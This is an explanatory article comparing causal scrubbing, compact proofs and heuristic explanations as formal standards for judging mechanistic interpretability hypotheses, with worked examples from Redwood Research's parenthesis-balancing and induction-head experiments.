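# Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and heuristic explanations as standards for explaining a neural network

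## What it means to explain a network's behavior

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers propose an account of what the parts do and then have to assess how good it is. They have mostly relied on their own judgment and on experiments devised case by case. Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and heuristic explanations are three attempts to replace that judgment with a formal standard. All three aim to explain the same kind of thing, but they differ in how much an explanation may leave out and in what to assume about whatever it omits.

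### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It computes its output layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers, which change with the input, are called activations. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the text that came next, so it is about 0.69 when that probability is one half and close to zero when it is near one. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of inputs on which the network's top answer is right. A network's overall loss and accuracy are defined only for a given input distribution, which specifies which inputs count and how often each occurs. The distribution might be every sequence of four whole numbers below 64, all equally likely, or text sampled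 from the web.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, fragments of words, numbers) and keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as a representation of the token. Each later layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original representation and everything the layers have computed so far. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one to that token and those before it, then adds transformed copies of their streams, scaled by these weights, to the current token's stream. Elhage and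 colleagues stress that which tokens a head copies from is separable from what it copies. Most transformers also have MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on each token separately. A final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible output.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained very small transformers, with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. From the dimensions they give, each model has 8,320 weights, and there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Over 151 training runs, the models averaged an accuracy of 0.9992. The researchers found that the head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. This is already an explanation of the network, and the rest of this section discusses what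 would make it a good one.

### Behavior as an average score

All three standards define the behavior to be explained in the same way. The definition requires a choice of a distribution of inputs x and a function f that runs the network on x and turns the result into a number. The behavior is then E[f(x)], the expected value of f(x) over the distribution.

*Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses this form for statements such as "the model gets low loss on this dataset", where f includes the loss. Gross and colleagues set f to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is the accuracy, and they look for a number b for which they can prove E[f] ≥ b. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets f to 1 when a detector classes the model's output as catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so the average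 is the probability of a catastrophic output.

An average over a dataset can describe many different behaviors, depending on which inputs the dataset includes. For example, language models tend to continue repeated patterns. If token A came before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the model will often predict B. To express this tendency as an average, Redwood Research restricts the dataset to prompts that contain AB and end in A, and takes B as the expected completion. The behavior is then the average loss on that set.

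An average can also hide errors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, cites work by Miller and colleagues on circuits, the subnetworks that researchers propose as explanations of how a model does a task. A circuit may come close to the full model's average performance and still approximate it badly on individual inputs, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Researchers can fix this within the framework by choosing an f that penalizes disagreement on each input, such as the squared difference between the circuit's output and the model's. But they have to think of doing so, and a good score under an f that lets errors cancel is weak evidence for an explanation.

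### Two demands on an account

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details. An explanation must therefore be both faithful to the network and simpler than it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's own process, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A description of a model as "deciding to soften bad news" may be plausible and still be false. The paper concludes that a check is worth something only if the explanation could fail it. Its example is a 2018 result by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some explanation methods give the same output after someone replaces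 the model's weights with random ones. Such methods cannot be explaining the model, however sensible their output looks. For Sharkey and colleagues, the test is whether a hypothesis makes good predictions about the network's behavior, including what happens when researchers intervene on its components.

An explanation should also be simpler than what it explains, but there is less agreement about what "simpler" means. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for explanations that are "legible", simple enough for a researcher to inspect and name. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures simplicity by description length, which it divides into the length needed to describe the structure of the model's computation, which is objective, and the length needed to interpret the components, which depends on the reader. ARC expects the structures inside large networks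 to be too complex for a person to understand in full, and it wants explanations in a formal language that an algorithm can process. Such an explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, so "simple" can't always mean easy for a person to understand or much smaller than the weights. Causal scrubbing, compact proofs and heuristic explanations do share the requirement that using an explanation should take far less computation than running the network on every input.

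Either demand is easy to meet if one ignores the other. For the network that picks the largest of four numbers, one could write out a table of all 16,777,216 inputs with their outputs, and include the activations in between to cover the mechanism. No account could be more faithful, but the table has about two thousand rows for every weight in the network, and someone who read all of it would still not know why the answers are right. For a large language model, nobody could write the table at all. The statement that the network's accuracy is at least 0% takes only one line, but it is true of every network and so gives no information about this one. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post of June 2024, puts these two at opposite corners of a plot of proof length against tightness, which is how close a proved bound comes to the true accuracy. Useful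 explanations have to lie somewhere between the corners.

### Ablation

The usual way to test faithfulness is to intervene on the network. An ablation replaces an activation, or the whole output of a component, with another value while the rest of the network runs as normal. The experimenter then measures how the behavior changes. If an account treats an attention head as irrelevant, ablating that head should change the behavior little.

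The result of an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over the input distribution. Resampling ablation sets it to its value on another, randomly drawn input. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Zero and mean ablation both replace its output with 0, which later layers never receive from it when the network runs normally. Resampling ablation replaces it with +1 or −1, which those layers do normally receive, but the value no longer depends on the current input.

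Few researchers defend zero ablation in principle. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods, points out that 0 has no inherent meaning for an activation that may ordinarily take another value. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. Zeroing this head could ruin the model, although its output carries no information. Mean ablation leaves the 100 in place. Mean-ablating the first-layer heads of the paper's own small transformer raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that those heads contribute little that depends on the input.

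Mueller and colleagues regard mean ablation as the more principled choice. Redwood Research rejects both mean and zero ablation because of what researchers usually mean when they say that part of a network doesn't matter. They mean that the network may rely on the activation having its ordinary range of values, but not on any information it carries about the particular input. The stronger claim, that the network makes no use of the activation at all, would nearly always fail if tested by inserting enormous numbers. Resampling tests the weaker claim directly, since it keeps the ordinary range and destroys the link to the input. Replacing the activation with a constant also removes the variation, and so tests a slightly different model.

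Replacing a component's activation, as resampling does, deletes information about the current input and can also insert false information, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. An activation from another input can lead the later layers to treat the current input as if it were that one, or leave them with a contradictory mixture. To isolate the effect of deletion, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average, and they prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input does less. They compared methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and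 17.7% as much as resampling. They interpret this as showing that most of the damage the older methods measure comes from spoofing.

Whether this counts against resampling depends on the purpose. Resampling gives an inflated figure for how much information a component supplies. This matters less when testing the claim that a component is irrelevant, because if the claim were true, a value from another input would do no harm of either kind. Either way, a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the ablation used, and Sharkey and colleagues list this dependence among the field's open problems.

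### The unexplained part

Every account of a real network leaves part of it unexplained, either by omitting that part or by treating it as unimportant. For the four-number network, the explanation that it attends to large numbers and copies them omits that attention scores depend slightly on a number's position in the sequence as well as its size. It also omits the last number's direct path to the output through the residual stream, which bypasses the head. When Gross and colleagues zero-ablated the position-dependent part of the attention scores, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993, so that part seems safe to ignore. But this task is small enough to run the model on every input. When that isn't possible, we need a rule for what to assume about the unexplained part, and the three standards differ most over this rule.

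Redwood Research published causal scrubbing in December 2022. The method takes a proposed explanation of a network's behavior and replaces activations in the parts of the network it leaves unexplained with activations from randomly drawn inputs. It simultaneously makes every other swap the explanation permits, then checks whether the behavior persists.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced compact proofs in June 2024. A proof cannot assume anything favorable that it has not established, so in effect it sets the unexplained part of the network to the values that hurt performance most, which the researchers call a pessimal ablation. The result is a guaranteed lower bound, which can be well below the network's true performance.

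Heuristic explanations come from ARC, whose work on them strongly influenced causal scrubbing in 2022, according to Redwood Research. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate of the behavior by presuming that the unexplained part has no relevant structure until someone points some out, and a later argument may overturn that estimate. In 2024, ARC proposed grading these explanations by how much surprise they remove. In 2025, it turned to whether they can match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation.

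An argument that a model is safe needs a standard for explaining the network because the average that matters may be far too small to measure by running the model on samples. ARC phrased this average in June 2026 as "how often will the model cause catastrophe". If sampling cannot measure it, the case that it is low must rest on an explanation of the network's internals and a defensible rule for whatever that explanation leaves out.

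## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation

Causal scrubbing can only test a precisely written explanation, because a program must use it to determine which activations are interchangeable. Redwood Research calls such an explanation a hypothesis, which consists of a graph of the network's computation, a graph of the simpler computation that supposedly explains it, and a map between the two.

### The formal hypothesis

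A computational graph represents a calculation as nodes joined by arrows. Each node performs one step, and the arrows show which earlier results it uses. The graph G includes both the network and the step that scores its output, so running G on an input x gives f(x). Researchers can choose how much of the network each node covers, such as a whole layer, an attention head or a single term in a sum, as long as G gives the same result as f on every input in the dataset.

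The graph I, for "interpretation", is the explanation. Its nodes compute quantities that a person can name, such as whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The map c sends each node of I to its own node of G, with input going to input and output to output. If one node of I feeds into another, the matching nodes of G must be connected in the same way. The nodes of G that have a counterpart in I are the important ones. By leaving out the rest, the researcher claims that the information they carry doesn't affect the behavior.

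Redwood Research illustrates this with a small network that predicts a true-or-false label from three numbers. In G, the nodes A, B and C each read the numbers, D combines their results, and the output node computes the loss of D's prediction against the label. In I, the counterpart of A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, the counterpart of B does the same for the second number, and the counterpart of D is true if either check succeeds. I has no counterpart for C or for the third number.

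The map c in this hypothesis doesn't specify how the network encodes the answers. A might output 17 for yes and −2 for no, or a vector whose direction depends on the answer. The test doesn't require the encoding, only the weaker implication that A's activation is interchangeable between any two inputs that give the same answer to A's question. Redwood Research considers this strong enough to test the hypotheses that interpretability researchers care about, but acknowledges that some wrong hypotheses will pass.

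The freedom to redraw G lets researchers express detailed claims. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the method by the same team (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues), lists common rewrites. If researchers think that a head's output a is roughly some simple function φ of the input, they can write a as φ + (a − φ), which changes nothing numerically, and then treat the remainder a − φ as unimportant. If φ is a poor approximation, the remainder will contain something the network uses, and scrambling it will worsen the network's performance. Chan and colleagues also count this freedom among the method's biggest theoretical problems, because two hypotheses may rest on graphs with such different shapes that nobody knows how to combine them.

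### The algorithm

A hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. An important activation may be replaced by its value on another input that agrees on the quantity the hypothesis assigns to it, and an unimportant activation may be replaced by its value on any input. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both with the label "true". The first number is greater than 3 in each, so A's activation on one can replace A's activation on the other. The same goes for D, since at least one of the first two numbers in each input is greater than 3. B's activations can't be swapped between these inputs, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

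Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run. Different parts of the network then have to run on different inputs, so it helps to picture G unfolded into a tree, in which every path from input to output starts from its own copy of the input. Swapping an activation is the same as swapping all the copies of the input that lead up to it. The algorithm works backward through this tree:

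1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and begin at the output node.
2. For each important parent of the current node (each important node that feeds into it), draw a new input at random from those that agree with the current reference on the parent's interpreted value. This input becomes the reference for that parent, and the procedure repeats from there.
3. For the unimportant parents of the current node, draw one input with no restriction, and use the activations that all of them take on it.
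4. Compute the current node from the activations collected in this way.

The recursion stops at the input. The researchers repeat the whole procedure for many reference inputs and average the results to get the scrubbed expectation, which they compare with the ordinary average E[f(x)]. If the hypothesis is right, the two should be close.

Suppose the reference is (5, 6, 7). For D, the algorithm samples an input whose first or second number is greater than 3, say (8, 0, 4), and then computes D as if for this new input. It therefore samples an input for A whose first number is greater than 3, say (4, 1, 9), and an input for B whose second number is not, say (2, 3, 5). C can have any input, say (1, 9, 2). Under the hypothesis, A uses only the first number, so A receives the 4 together with the second and third numbers of another random input. B receives its 3 with first and third numbers chosen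 the same way. D then combines three activations that come from unrelated inputs, none of which is (5, 6, 7). The reference contributes only its label, which the output node uses to score the result. Both checks succeed on (5, 6, 7), but only A's succeeds here. The hypothesis allows this difference because D's counterpart records only whether at least one check succeeded.

Step 3 samples one random input for each node that has unimportant parents, and all of that node's unimportant parents share it. Redwood Research chose this because the score would otherwise depend on how someone drew the graph. Without sharing, an unimportant attention layer with eight heads would get one random input if G showed it as a single node and eight if G showed the heads separately. Researchers who want separate samples can rewrite G to get them, which makes the hypothesis more demanding.

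The swaps preserve everything that the interpretation relies on. Suppose 30% of the dataset gives the answer yes at A. The reference input will come from that group 30% of the time, and the algorithm then redraws from the same group, so each input in the dataset remains as likely as it was. Chan and colleagues apply this argument node by node to show that each node of I receives each combination of values exactly as often as in a normal run. They then prove that causal scrubbing has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most random, of all the ways of assigning inputs to the tree that meet this condition. It therefore breaks every statistical relationship that the hypothesis doesn't require.

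Step 2 treats two inputs as interchangeable only if they agree exactly. If a component encodes a continuous quantity, inputs with nearly equal values can't be swapped, even though most researchers would accept the swap. The dataset must also contain other inputs that agree. Redwood Research points out that probably only one web text has a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at 13, 46 and 234. The algorithm could then only draw the same text again, which tests nothing. Redwood has experimented with a generalized version in which a hypothesis assigns probabilities to swaps, but found unresolved conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

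### The case for resampling

Ordinary ablation of a component is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis treats that component as unimportant and everything else as important. One could run the same recursion with zeros or averages in place of the unimportant activations. Redwood objects that this would test a slightly different network, and Chan and colleagues also give examples of how the results can mislead.

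If a component never outputs its mean value, as when it outputs only +1 or −1 and averages 0, training hasn't determined how later layers respond to that value. Suppose a network that predicts a quantity happens to give larger answers when one irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then increases the error on data where the network tends to predict too high, which makes the component look useful, and reduces the error where the network tends to predict too low. Replacing the component's output with its output on another input causes neither of these artifacts.

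Replacing a component's output with a constant can also hide that the component matters. Chan and colleagues imagine a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. The network normally computes its answer from modules M1 and M2, but if M2 outputs zero, it falls back on M3 and does almost as well. Zero ablation of M2 triggers this fallback, so M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling instead gives the network a normal-looking but wrong value from M2, and performance drops. Chan and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, and Li and Janson would call part of the drop spoofing. But resampling still correctly rejects the claim being tested, that M2 doesn't matter.

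Random noise is another possible replacement. Causal tracing, an earlier method for locating where a network stores a fact, adds Gaussian noise to activations and then restores them one at a time. Redwood Research objects that noise takes the network outside its normal range and may have no effect on an activation much larger than the noise.

### Loss recovered

A scrubbed loss of 0.5 means little without something to compare it with. Chan and colleagues place it on a scale between two reference losses:

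loss recovered = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_intact) / (L_shuffled − L_intact)

Here L_intact is the loss of the unmodified network, and L_shuffled is its loss with the correct labels randomly shuffled among the inputs. Trivial hypotheses can score 100% or 0%. If I has a single node that computes the correct label, the algorithm can only swap the network's whole output between inputs with the same label, which leaves the average loss unchanged and gives 100%. If no node in I corresponds to the network's output, the algorithm can swap outputs between any inputs, which is equivalent to shuffling the labels and gives 0%.

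Scores above 100% or below 0% are possible, because a scrubbed network can do better than the intact one or worse than the shuffled baseline. Chan and colleagues describe the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and warn against reading it as a real fraction. The shuffled baseline is also easy to beat. A network that is confidently right on its own inputs will be confidently wrong when the labels no longer match, and its loss will be higher than if it had ignored the input and guessed with suitable caution. Chan and colleagues kept this baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses.

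### A network that checks parentheses

Redwood's first test case was a transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, as (()) is and )( is not. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and handles strings of up to 40 parentheses. Chan and colleagues had already used ad hoc methods to form a hypothesis about how it worked, and the experiment tested that hypothesis more strictly. They used only randomly generated strings, on which the network's loss is 0.0003 and its accuracy 99.99%. Shuffling the labels raises the loss to 4.30.

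According to their account, the network works from right to left. At each position it computes the proportion of opening parentheses between there and the end of the string. A balanced string passes two tests on these proportions. Over the whole string, the proportion must be exactly one half, which means equal numbers of each kind (the count test). And it must never exceed one half at any position, since that would mean an opening parenthesis that nothing later closes (the horizon test). The researchers label heads by layer and number, starting from zero, and they divided their account into three claims:

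- **Claim 1.** Only three heads matter for what reaches the final output directly. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report whether the string passes the count test and begins with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 reports whether it passes the horizon test.
- **Claim 2.** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first parenthesis's position. Head 0.0 has written the overall proportion there, along a particular direction, and the token itself shows whether the string starts correctly.
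- **Claim 3.** Head 2.1 reads every position, and at each one it uses only whether the horizon test holds there.

They ran each version on 2,000 scrubbed samples.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Claim 1 without the check on the first parenthesis | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
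| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Claims 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The first version of claim 1 assumed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compared the counts. The algorithm could therefore take a head's output on a string such as )((), which has equal numbers of open and close parentheses but starts with a close parenthesis, and insert it into a run for a balanced string. The head's output also reflected the bad start, so the scrubbed network often called balanced strings unbalanced. With the extra condition, the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65, and the loss on unbalanced strings also fell slightly. Chan and colleagues note that they could not have seen from the 88% alone that anything was missing. Most random strings that fail one test also fail the other, so a slightly wrong description of what a head detects can still score well.

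One test of claim 2 checked that head 0.0 contributes by replacing its output on these paths with its output on a random string. Recovery fell from 88% to 84%, a small drop but in the expected direction. Another test replaced the head's output with the predicted function φ of the proportion, plus a remainder swapped at random, and recovery stayed at 88%. This supports the idea that the head writes the proportion along one direction.

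Claim 3 caused the most trouble. Its first form brought recovery down to 77% and raised the loss on balanced strings to 3.61. Head 0.0 pays some attention to positions before the current one, so a failure earlier in the string can leave traces at a position where the horizon test holds. Head 2.1 responds to signs of failure at any position. The algorithm draws a separate string for each position, up to 40 of them, and one draw with a misleading trace is enough to turn a balanced verdict into an unbalanced one. If each draw had a 2% chance of containing such a trace, 40 draws would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. Adjusting the proportion to allow for head 0.0's attention to earlier positions raised recovery to 84%.

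With all three claims in place, a single run of the scrubbed network combines as many as 51 different strings. Four feed each of heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 feed head 2.1, and one supplies everything that is unimportant under the hypothesis. The result is 72%, which Redwood Research takes to mean that the hypothesis is "subtly incorrect in several ways". One possible reason is that head 1.1 seems to detect some horizon failures and pass that information to head 2.0, along a path that claim 2 leaves out.

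### Induction in a small language model

The second test case used real text and concerned induction, the tendency to continue repeated patterns. Chan and colleagues studied a transformer trained on web text, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. They looked at which tokens the heads attended to and identified two in the upper layer, 1.5 and 1.6, as induction heads, meaning heads behind this tendency.

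To focus on induction, they kept only prompts that ended in a token from a selected list. After these tokens, repeating what followed the same token earlier in the text is usually a better guess than choosing a word that commonly comes next. They scored the network on the word that actually followed, whether or not it was a repeat, because they also wanted to explain how the network decides when to use induction. On these prompts the intact network's loss was 0.160. When they ran only the two induction heads on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213.

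They measured recovery as a share of this 0.053 gap, so 0% means that the induction heads receive no useful information while the rest of the network works normally. This baseline is much more demanding than shuffled labels. If 0% were set at the loss with shuffled labels, nearly all the results below would be close to 100%, because mismatching the predicted words would raise the loss by far more than 0.053. The percentages are therefore not comparable with those from the parenthesis network.

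The hypotheses concern how an induction head gets its inputs. For each token, an attention head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. How much one token attends to another depends on how well its query matches the other's key, and the head then copies the other token's value. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley", which the network splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs". On the usual account, a head in the lower layer has marked "ley" with the token before it, "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head's query matches the key of the marked "ley", so the head copies "ley" into the prediction. The query and the value should therefore come directly from the tokens, and the key from the lower-layer head that attends to the previous token.

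This first hypothesis recovered 35%. Scrubbing one input at a time, by restricting it to its supposed source, recovered 90% for the value, 79% for the key and 51% for the query, so the hypothesis was least accurate for the query.

| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Average attention of all lower heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
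| Last three tokens for query and key | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four lower heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of them treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Regular exceptions of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement accounted for the fact that attention heads often attend partly to the current token. Each lower-layer head then adds a predictable, transformed copy of that token to the residual stream, which the induction heads could have learned to use. Chan and colleagues let the query and value depend on what all the lower heads contribute from the current token, and the key on what they contribute from the previous token. They took the lower heads' attention weights from an unrelated text, so the induction heads could benefit from the typical attention weights but not from how the weights varied with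 the actual text. Recovery rose from 35% to 62%.

Next they let the query and the key depend on the last three tokens instead of one, because an induction head might respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" both do in the example. This change brought recovery to 76%. They tried different sets of nearby positions, and three tokens was the smallest window that captured nearly all of the effect.

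The remaining loss came largely from three lower-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to earlier copies of the current token. These copies can be anywhere, so attention weights taken from another text fall on the wrong positions. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head entirely unscrubbed raised recovery to 91%, but the hypothesis then didn't explain what the four heads do. In the lowest layer, a head computes the same value for every copy of a token, so attending to an earlier copy produces the same output as attending to the current token. The researchers therefore rewrote each of the three heads' outputs as what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus a remainder, and let the algorithm swap the remainder. They used this rewrite for the query and went back to the three-token version for the key. This more precise hypothesis recovered 86%.

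The researchers also refined their explanation of the previous-token head, which behaves unusually after certain quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to". They sorted positions into typical and atypical, and let the algorithm replace the head's attention only with its attention at a position of the same type. They recovered 89%, even though this rule groups together exceptions that work differently.

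These gains show that causal scrubbing can guide a researcher from a rough explanation to a better one, as Redwood intended. They also revise the standard account of induction, at least for this small network, because its induction heads draw on several sources that the standard account omits. But except for the rule about quotation marks and the like, the hypotheses specify only which paths carry information to the induction heads, and the algorithm swaps the values on the other paths. The hypotheses assign no meaning to most of the values on the paths they keep, so the 86% supports a much less detailed claim than the parenthesis hypothesis makes.

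### Why more specific hypotheses score lower

In both experiments the score fell when the researchers made more claims about how a part of the network works. Each additional claim permits more swaps, often several layers deep. These swaps are harmless if all the claims are exactly right, but if a claim is only nearly right, each swap may replace a value with one that the network treats differently, and later nodes compute with the result.

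The errors from separate claims roughly add up. On the parenthesis network, adding claim 2 to claim 1 gave a loss of 0.53 and adding claim 3 instead gave 0.68, while all three claims together gave 1.22, almost exactly the sum. In the refined induction hypothesis, the shortfalls for query, key and value were 3, 9 and 3 points, and scrubbing all three gave a shortfall of 14. So a long explanation can score badly even when no piece of it is badly wrong.

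A score therefore has to be read together with how specific the hypothesis is. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single important node scores 100%, because it permits no internal swaps. Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways to revise a hypothesis. Making it more specific usually lowers the score, because it permits more swaps. Making it more accurate, by replacing an interpreted quantity with one closer to what the network computes, should raise the score. So should making it more comprehensive, by including paths previously treated as unimportant. It matters how a researcher raised the score. The 91% on induction came from making the hypothesis less specific about four heads, and 86% with a definite account of three of them is arguably the better result.

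Greater detail doesn't always lower the score. In the parenthesis experiment, Chan and colleagues split the signal that head 2.1 reads at each position into parts and drew the parts from separate strings. This should have been a harder test, but recovery rose from 77% to 84% because mixing parts from several strings diluted the misleading traces of failure that had lowered the earlier score. The researchers rejected the improvement as unjustified, since the same hypothesis also allows all the parts to come from one string, which gives 77% again.

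## What a causal scrubbing score shows

A score near 100% means that the network's average loss barely changed when the algorithm made the swaps a hypothesis permits. It doesn't prove that the hypothesis is correct, because false or seriously incomplete explanations can also score well, as Redwood Research warned from the start.

### How a wrong explanation can pass

The algorithm uses a hypothesis only to sort inputs into groups whose activations are interchangeable, so it can't distinguish two features that sort the dataset in the same way. Suppose a dataset contains only French questions and English statements, and one component of the network detects French. A researcher who believes that it detects questions will get the same swaps, and the same score, as one who believes that it detects French. If the two features are highly but not perfectly correlated, the wrong hypothesis will lose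 only a little. More detail can sometimes expose the mistake. If the researcher adds that the component reads only the question mark, the algorithm will replace the other words, which the component was using, and the score will drop. Mistaking French for questions doesn't affect predictions about more sentences of the same two kinds, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the network treats a French statement.

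A claim also passes if it is about a property that no two inputs in the dataset share, such as particular names at particular positions, because the algorithm has no other input to swap in. Researchers could avoid this if they could construct new inputs with the property instead of searching the dataset for them.

A hypothesis can also score well because its omissions cancel out. A network may rely on a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong, and have other components that counteract it. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, some heads copy a name into the prediction, and others counteract the copying. Suppose that, on a sentence where copying gives the right answer, the copying heads raise the right name's score by 3, the counteracting heads lower it by 1, and an unnoticed component raises it by 1, for a total of 3. A researcher who knows only about the copying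 heads will treat the rest as unimportant. The algorithm will then replace the other components' outputs with their outputs on unrelated sentences, which on average neither raise nor lower this name's score. The total is still about 3, so the hypothesis scores close to 100% and the researcher has no reason to look for the missing component.

Scrubbing can improve a network's performance by breaking a harmful correlation. For example, two error terms might always be equal, either both +1 or both −1. Their sum is then +2 or −2, and its square is always 4. If a hypothesis treats the terms as separate, the algorithm draws them from different inputs, so they cancel half the time and the square averages 2. This lowers a loss that depends on squared error, and the gain can hide a real flaw elsewhere in the hypothesis. Redwood expects this problem where a network represents several unrelated features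 with the same neurons, because the features interfere with one another. The parenthesis network's unjustified rise from 77% to 84% was an example of this effect.

Chan and colleagues also constructed an example in which the hypothesis leaks the right answers into the network. The network plays a game in which it can guess a bit that it cannot compute or say "I don't know". In easy mode, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" earns nothing in either mode. The network's best strategy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, which earns 0.25 points on average if the modes are equally common.

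One false hypothesis is that the network gives its usual guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. When the reference is a hard input whose correct answer is 1, the algorithm can substitute any input for which the hypothetical output is 1. Half of these are other hard inputs, on which the network outputs "I don't know". The other half are easy inputs on which it guesses 1, which is correct for the reference. The scrubbed network therefore scores 5 points on average in hard mode, and its overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. A result so much better than the intact network's would look suspicious, but a smaller leak of correct answers could offset a real error and give a score near 100%.

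### Letting an adversary add to the hypothesis

As a remedy, Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add claims to a hypothesis and choose the ones that change the scrubbed behavior most. The adversary might claim that a neglected component matters, or that two activations must come from the same input. The algorithm then makes only the swaps that both the original hypothesis and the adversary's version permit. If no addition changes the result much, the researcher has some reason to think the hypothesis omits nothing important.

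This would catch most of the cases above. In the sentence about Mary and John, the adversary would declare the inhibiting heads important, and the right name's score would fall from 3 to 2, which shows that the hypothesis had left something out. The adversary would also require the two error terms to come from the same input, which restores their average squared sum to 4. In the guessing game, it would point out that the network behaves differently in the two modes. The algorithm could then replace hard inputs only with other hard inputs, and the extra 5 points would disappear.

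An adversary wouldn't help with the French questions. Adding the correct hypothesis would change nothing, because it permits exactly the same swaps as the wrong one. An adversary also couldn't test a property that no two inputs share. Both problems come from the dataset, and researchers need new inputs to solve them.

The remedy is also unfinished, because combining hypotheses whose graphs have incompatible shapes is an unsolved problem. ARC, which contributed much of the idea, had worked on essentially the same problem without success. The explanations that survive may be too complicated for people to understand. Chan and colleagues also suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation the way a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. They therefore accept an explanation that passes only provisionally, since a further argument may overturn it.

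### Comparison with causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues' causal abstraction framework also tests explanations by swapping activations between inputs. Its main difference from causal scrubbing is that it includes swaps that should change the output. An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a small network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, holds their sum in a neuron called L3 and the third number in another called L1, and then adds the two values.

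To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 3, 5) but replaces L3's activation with its activation on (4, 5, 6). According to the hypothesis, the first sum is now 9 instead of 4, so the output should be 9 + 5 = 14. If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 holds the sum of the first two numbers. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the prediction. A network can add every set of three numbers correctly and still have a poor interchange intervention accuracy, because it may compute the total in another way.

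Causal scrubbing would swap L3's activation only between inputs whose first two numbers have the same sum, such as (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 8), and the output should stay at 9. Geiger and colleagues point out that the algorithm uses the simpler computation only to choose inputs that give the same value, and never changes a value in it. So it never tests whether changing the sum has the predicted effect. But causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those the explanation treats as important.

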